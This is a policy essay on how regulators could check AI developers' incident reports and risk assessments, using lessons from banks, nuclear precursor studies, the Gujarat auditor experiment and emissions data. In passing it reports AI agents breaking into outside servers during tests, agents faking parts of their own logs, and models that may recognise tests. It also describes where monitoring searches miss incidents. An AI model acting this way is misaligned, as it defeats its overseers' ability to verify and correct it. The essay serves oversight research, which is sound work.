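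A bank can understate the risk of rare, large losses without making a false statement. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks built their risk models, including the simulation method and the amount of past data. These choices systematically affected the risk that banks reported, and banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. AI developers have at least as much freedom. They decide which scenarios to test, how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, and how much to rely on safeguards that have never faced a determined attacker.

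The nuclear industry's reply to the first precursor study shows how hard such choices can be to judge. In 1982 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, said the study's estimated accident rate was thirty times too high. As Minogue describes it, the institute counted reactor-years into 1982 but left out any precursors from 1979 to 1982, which automatically lowered the rate. It also reasonably gave credit for repairs made since Three Mile Island. When the NRC's contractors analysed 1980 and 1981, their estimate fell to 0.16 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure. The industry was therefore partly right that the rate was lower, even though its method was biased.

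AI firms also have reasons to exaggerate. A warning that AI could endanger humanity suggests that the firm's products are powerful and attracts attention from investors and politicians. Regulation can also burden smaller rivals more. A $10 million compliance programme takes 0.1% of revenue at a firm that earns $10 billion and 10% at a firm that earns $100 million. California reduces large firms' advantage by applying some duties only to large developers.

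The evidence that firms act on these motives to exaggerate is weak. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but so did many academics who had no product to sell. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 might be an attempt to burden competitors, but a firm with that aim would probably have supported the law from the start. Nobody has measured exaggeration by AI firms the way Begley and colleagues measured understatement by banks.

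Both motives can affect the same firm, because they apply to different statements. A developer gains from saying that AI in general may become dangerous but loses from saying that a model it is about to release already is. An official should therefore expect a firm's general warnings to tend to overstate risk and its safety assessments of its own products to tend to understate it. The bias need not make the conclusion wrong. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, but found the company's supporting report inadequate.

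Nobody can test an estimate of catastrophic risk against daily results, but regulators could apply the banks' test to more frequent events. Each quarter, a developer could state a number of control incidents that it expects to have only a one in 100 chance of exceeding. If its estimates were accurate, the chance of exceeding that number in three of the next eight quarters would be about one in 20,000, so officials would have good reason to doubt the assessments of rarer dangers from a firm that did so. The test would work only if the firm also had to check a fixed share of its agents' runs.

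### Catastrophes are hard to hide

A firm could hardly conceal an event that killed 50 people, because hospitals, families and journalists would know about it. Cirillo and Taleb make a similar argument about wars. They think historians of Europe, Asia and Africa are unlikely to have overlooked a conflict with a million or more deaths, so the wars missing from Cirillo and Taleb's own list are mostly smaller ones. When they repeatedly deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, the heavy tail remained in more than 99% of the trials. It disappeared only when they deleted mostly the very largest events, such as the world wars.

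Records of AI harm contain no catastrophes, so any estimate of their risk has to come from smaller events, which firms miss or withhold. A firm might also be able to hide its model's part in a disaster that everyone knew about. For example, if someone used a chatbot to plan an attack, the police might never find the conversations.

Firms' reports therefore probably don't understate catastrophes that have happened, at least where the role of AI is visible. They do understate precursors. If firms report a fifth of them, an estimate based on the reports will be a fifth of what it should be, and lower still if firms withhold the worst cases. The bank studies suggest that firms are likely to understate risk in their own assessments whenever an honest answer would be expensive, but they give no figure that a regulator could use to correct an AI developer's estimate.

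A reporting threshold tied to mass harm makes the problem with precursors worse because it excludes the events from which officials could estimate the risk. If American nuclear plants had needed to report only severe core damage, the NRC would have received one report for 1969 to 1979 instead of about 19,400, and it would not have been about Davis-Besse. A mass-harm definition is less of a problem in the rules on risk assessments, because a firm can assess a catastrophe that has not happened.

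Even under California's deception clause, the developer judges whether an event raises the risk of catastrophe, so its bias in assessing its own risk also affects which events it reports. Nuclear plants report a failed safety system whether or not they think it brought the core closer to damage, and the NRC's analysts then work out how close the core came.

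## Checking firms' reports independently

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned of a failed generator at the Waterford plant through its own inspection, because the plant had not filed an event report. Cruise reported its San Francisco crash but omitted that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian. A regulator can check a report like Cruise's by requesting the records behind it, but it needs a source the firm does not control to find incidents that nobody reported.

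*Independent verification* means checking a firm's report against evidence the firm does not control. An audit of the firm's own files only partly meets this definition, even if the auditor is honest, because the firm made the files and keeps them.

| Method | Can it expose a false report? | Can it find an unreported incident? | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File audit | Yes | Only if somebody recorded the incident and the auditor can draw from all the files | Events that nobody logged |
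| Outside measurement | Yes | Yes, if the harm leaves a trace outside the firm | Events inside the firm |
| Statistical screening | It can only raise suspicion | Rarely | Figures that are all too low by the same proportion |
| Affected third parties | Yes | Yes, if they notice the harm and can trace it | Near misses and harms with no obvious culprit |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, including near misses | Whatever no employee noticed or dared to mention |
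| Government testing | Sometimes, by repeating the firm's test | Yes, for what happens during the test | Past events, and models the government cannot get |

### How many files an auditor has to open

Suppose that 5% of a firm's files conceal an incident it should have reported. The chance that *n* files picked at random are all harmless is 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95.

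If about 5% of a firm's files contain a concealed incident, an auditor who checks 59 files at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The required sample is almost the same whether the firm has 5,000 files or five million, but it grows quickly if concealment is rarer or if the auditor fails to recognise some of the incidents.

| Share of files that conceal an incident | Files needed if the auditor recognises every one | Files needed if the auditor recognises half |
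|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The 95% is the chance of finding at least one wrongly closed file, and the chance of finding any particular one is much lower. Suppose staff at a developer looked into 1,200 unusual events last year and closed them all as not reportable. If they closed 60 of these wrongly, an auditor who reads 59 files at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they closed only one wrongly, the chance of finding it is about 5%. Random audits therefore deter a firm that conceals incidents habitually but do little to deter one that hides a single severe case, so an auditor should also read every file about the most serious kinds of event.

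Random sampling works well for closed cases, where bad decisions may be fairly common, but poorly for raw transcripts, where evidence of harm can be very rare. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins. If each had left its evidence in a single transcript, an auditor would have had to read about 89,000 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one break-in.

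Software has to do that kind of search, so the auditor's job is to test the software. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as bad. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the search catches every serious break-in, because a search that missed half of all break-ins would still find all four about one time in 16.

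An auditor could measure the search's miss rate better by planting artificial incidents among the transcripts. If the search found all 100 planted incidents, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 3%, at least for incidents like the planted ones. The economist David Rahman proposed a theoretical contract that uses a similar method, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person paid to watch reports it.

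These checks don't help if the firm's list of files is incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the January break-in. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. An auditor who had read all of the original 141,000 transcripts would still have missed the January case. Auditors should therefore first check the firm's list against another source, such as a cloud supplier's records of computing time. The episode also supports outside review, since preparing for it exposed the gap.

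Records can be false as well as missing. Agents faked parts of their own logs in the OpenAI case, and an auditor who reads only those logs will believe the false entries.

### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors with access to the right records may still report false results. In most industries the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a customer by reporting too many problems. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of removing this incentive to underreport in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

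Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit with pollution readings from three visits. The written rules were strict. One team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost up to about 40,000 to carry out properly, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

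The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and, by lot, put 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
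- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of these plants, without telling the auditors beforehand.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New rules |
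|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| The colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about four fifths. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the scheme.

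Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average readings falling by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which roughly halves if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

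Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the scheme began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors faced repeat readings but plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business.

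The reform made audit reports more truthful but did not lead more plants to submit them. About 70% of plants under the new rules submitted an audit in each year, compared with 74% of other plants in the first year and 64% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Better auditors would similarly do little to uncover incidents that an AI firm never recorded.

Gujarat's auditors also had an easier task than an AI auditor would. A college engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same gas, but two competent people can disagree about whether a transcript shows a model deceiving anyone. Gujarat's regulator also punished plants for bad results. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them, so an honest reading could have serious consequences for a plant.

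### Air monitors and first digits

Regulators can use outside measurements to check a firm's reports without relying on its records. Since the 1980s, American factories have reported their toxic emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Plants reported large drops, but the monitors did not always record similar drops. This alone does not prove that any particular plant lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and neighbouring factories.

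They then looked at the first digits of the reported figures. A quantity that grows by a steady percentage spends much longer between 100 and 200, where it has to double, than between 800 and 900, where it needs only another eighth. Many collections of figures that run from very small to very large therefore follow *Benford's law*, under which the share of numbers whose first digit is *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

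In many data sets, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and under 5% with 9. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly. De Marchi and Hamilton used this pattern to check plants' reports of their chemical emissions against readings from air monitors. They reasoned that where the first digits of the monitors' readings became steadily less common from 1 to 9, those of the plants' reports should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow the pattern, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates.

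This test can miss firms that misreport. If every plant reported exactly a tenth of its true emissions, the first digits would not change. The test can also flag honest firms, because a manager who estimates emissions and rounds to 500 will disturb the pattern. Accuracy may change over time. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied the same law to lead reports in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and found that accuracy had improved.

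Unlike digit tests, physical measurement can show how large a reporting error is. Oil & Gas Watch reported on a study that compared benzene levels in the air with the levels implied by refineries' reports and found that refineries had under-reported by as much as 28-fold. Firms also make errors that make them look worse. ProPublica prepared to investigate apparently scandalous emissions in the Toxics Release Inventory, then discovered that the figures were wrong. The figures were public on the EPA's website, so publishing data does not ensure that anyone checks it.

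AI developers file too few incident reports for a first-digit test to work. It may be more useful to look for bunching like that of Gujarat's pollution readings just under the legal limit. A regulator could check whether a firm's severity scores bunch just below the level that triggers a report, or whether its discovery dates tend to fall exactly 14 days before it files under a 15-day rule. Either pattern would justify inspecting the firm's files.

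Outsiders can also measure some AI systems directly. If a firm says its chatbot mishandles 8% of conversations about suicide, a university can run several hundred test conversations and compare the results. Researchers can put decoy servers on the internet and record which agents try to break in. Neither method works for a model the firm uses only internally.

### Victims and employees

A victim doesn't need access to the developer's files, but has to notice the harm and work out who caused it, as Hugging Face did. A regulator could make this easier by requiring developers to register the internet addresses that their test systems use. A company that found unusual traffic in its logs could then ask whether the address it came from was registered. California could also require its officials to review reports from the public, which are one of the few sources that developers do not control.

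Near misses have no victims, so an employee is often the only person who can reveal one, as with the unauthorised messages that OpenAI staff saw in May. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

The law's main protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a safety researcher who raises an alarm qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the servers and finds the same evidence may not. The employee must also have reasonable grounds to believe either that the firm has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Few of the 2026 incidents would clearly meet that second condition.

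California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees than SB 53 does, if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. But a firm that stays silent about an incident below SB 53's threshold commits no breach, so the narrow definition of an incident also weakens this protection. Extending SB 53's protection to any employee or contractor who reports a control incident or near miss would fill the gap with little added burden, though it would probably produce some mistaken reports that an official would have to sort.

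### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside checks of an AI developer's claims so far come from METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers risks from the company's own models, including *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely. It also listed weaknesses in its case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believed.

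METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented, without altering its conclusions.

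The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training, so the conclusion may not hold as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

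Their most serious doubt was whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the methods always give a "low" result when the risk is low, but also give one nine times in ten when it is high. A reader who thought low and high risk equally likely should become only 53% confident that the risk is low after a "low" result. Even if the company reported its results honestly, a regulator would learn almost nothing from them.

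METR's access has since grown. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The company wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, hold no shares in the firm they assess and do not depend on it financially. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six evaluators and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

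METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

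Seeing the private files also let METR compare them with Anthropic's public statements. The company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it left readers more confident that the speedup was below two than the company was. Digit tests and outside monitors could not have detected this difference.

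METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated R&D. METR published its original and revised reviews together and expected Anthropic to amend the public report.

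In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

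The point about access is hard to answer, because no law requires Anthropic to let METR in. The charge of partiality fits the record less well, since METR has called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate and said that Anthropic redacted most of what mattered. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk each time, and nobody has repeated its work to see whether another evaluator would agree. The Gujarat researchers could detect lenient auditors only because someone else repeated the auditors' readings.

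METR has also put the same questions to several firms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. When several firms take part in the same exercise, it is harder for any one of them to choose a scope that makes it look good.

### Government testers and hired auditors

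A government tester avoids the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the firm it tests. When the UK AI Security Institute found a Claude model misbehaving in one of the institute's own tests, it could publish the result without asking Anthropic. But a test shows only how a model behaves under the test's conditions, and a government can face pressures of its own.

The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House also negotiates with the AI companies and wants American models to succeed. If it delayed an awkward finding, outsiders would have trouble telling. Requiring the centre to publish its results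 by a fixed date, with only security details removed, would protect it better than assurances of independence.

The federal government otherwise relies on auditors that the firms hire. On 3 December, the leaders of the White House's AI task force and the companies that signed its Accord on Super Intelligence agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, gives the end of December as the deadline for hiring external safety auditors. Firms would not break the law by missing this deadline.

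A company can easily meet a hiring deadline with a weak auditor, and each company will apparently choose its own, as the plants in Gujarat did. Since the reports go only to the board, the arrangement will mostly help directors who want to know what their managers have missed.

California has gone further in law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. On 18 November, the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state's experts recommend that it set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They also want wider incident reporting and power for the state to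 order a dangerous model shut down.

The legislature has yet to act on these recommendations. The governor's announcement doesn't specify who would choose and pay the auditors, which Gujarat's experience suggests is the most important decision. AB 1405's registry would be a good starting point. The state could assign auditors from it at random, pay them from a levy on the large developers, and have a different auditor repeat part of the work.

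The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while letting government bodies verify the claims. It concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information on serious incidents. The EU has a similar weakness. GovAI points out that EU rules may require a developer to report an incident but do not require an independent investigation of it.

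The arrangements already in use or agreed differ most on selection and publication:

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker? | Who pays? | What access? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | Visits arranged beforehand | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat's experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The same visits, plus unannounced repeat readings | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator |
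| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR took no fee for its November assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Internal tools, data and staff interviews | METR, but Anthropic may redact |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | The company's safety controls | Reports go to the board |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | The model, in the institute's own tests | The institute |

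METR's arrangement improves on the old Gujarat system in payment and access, but hardly at all in selection. The British institute has the most freedom to publish but sees much less of what goes on inside the company. A regulator would want both METR's access and the institute's independence, but no arrangement so far has both.

### Trade secrets, security and the shortage of auditors

Companies object that auditors will learn how their models work. The worry is reasonable, because a rival could save months by learning which training methods worked. This justifies limits on what an auditor publishes, but is a much weaker reason to withhold facts from a regulator who must keep them confidential.

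An auditor with the complete file can also judge whether the redactions are fair. When Anthropic published an earlier report on whether a model might sabotage its work, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. A regulator could require such an assessment with every redacted report.

Auditors can also take confidential knowledge to their next job. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them misused information, but a developer will hesitate to open its files to someone who may soon work for a competitor. A ban on joining a rival for a year or two after an audit would ease that fear, though it would make auditing a less attractive job.

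Security is the better argument for restricting access. Each extra person with access to a model's weights is another person a thief can bribe or deceive, and records of dangerous capabilities could help an attacker. But auditors seldom need the weights and can read most records without copying them. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, which reduces the risk of leaks but leaves Anthropic in control of the systems the evaluators use. Users' conversations need more care than internal test logs because the users never agreed to let an auditor read them.

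Auditors are also in short supply. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's November assessment took about 11 weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, and included some 15 interviews. That is roughly 27 weeks of one person's work on a single question at a single firm. At that rate, examining three questions at each of the accord's six signatories twice a year would take about 980 weeks of work a year, or some 21 people working full-time.

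Independent checks would cost little for an industry of this size, so money is not the main obstacle. Few people understand frontier models, hold no shares in the firms and have never worked closely with the staff they would audit. Consultancies could supply more people, but many of them also earn money by installing the same companies' products. Gujarat could assign auditors at random because 42 audit firms worked in the two regions in the first year. A regulator with only two or three competent evaluators cannot do that, and a developer will soon know whom to expect.

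Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would also let scarce experts cover more work. If evaluators wrote down their procedures and kept their samples, a regulator could have someone else redo a random fifth of the work, as the colleges did in Gujarat. That would take about four people, based on the figures above.
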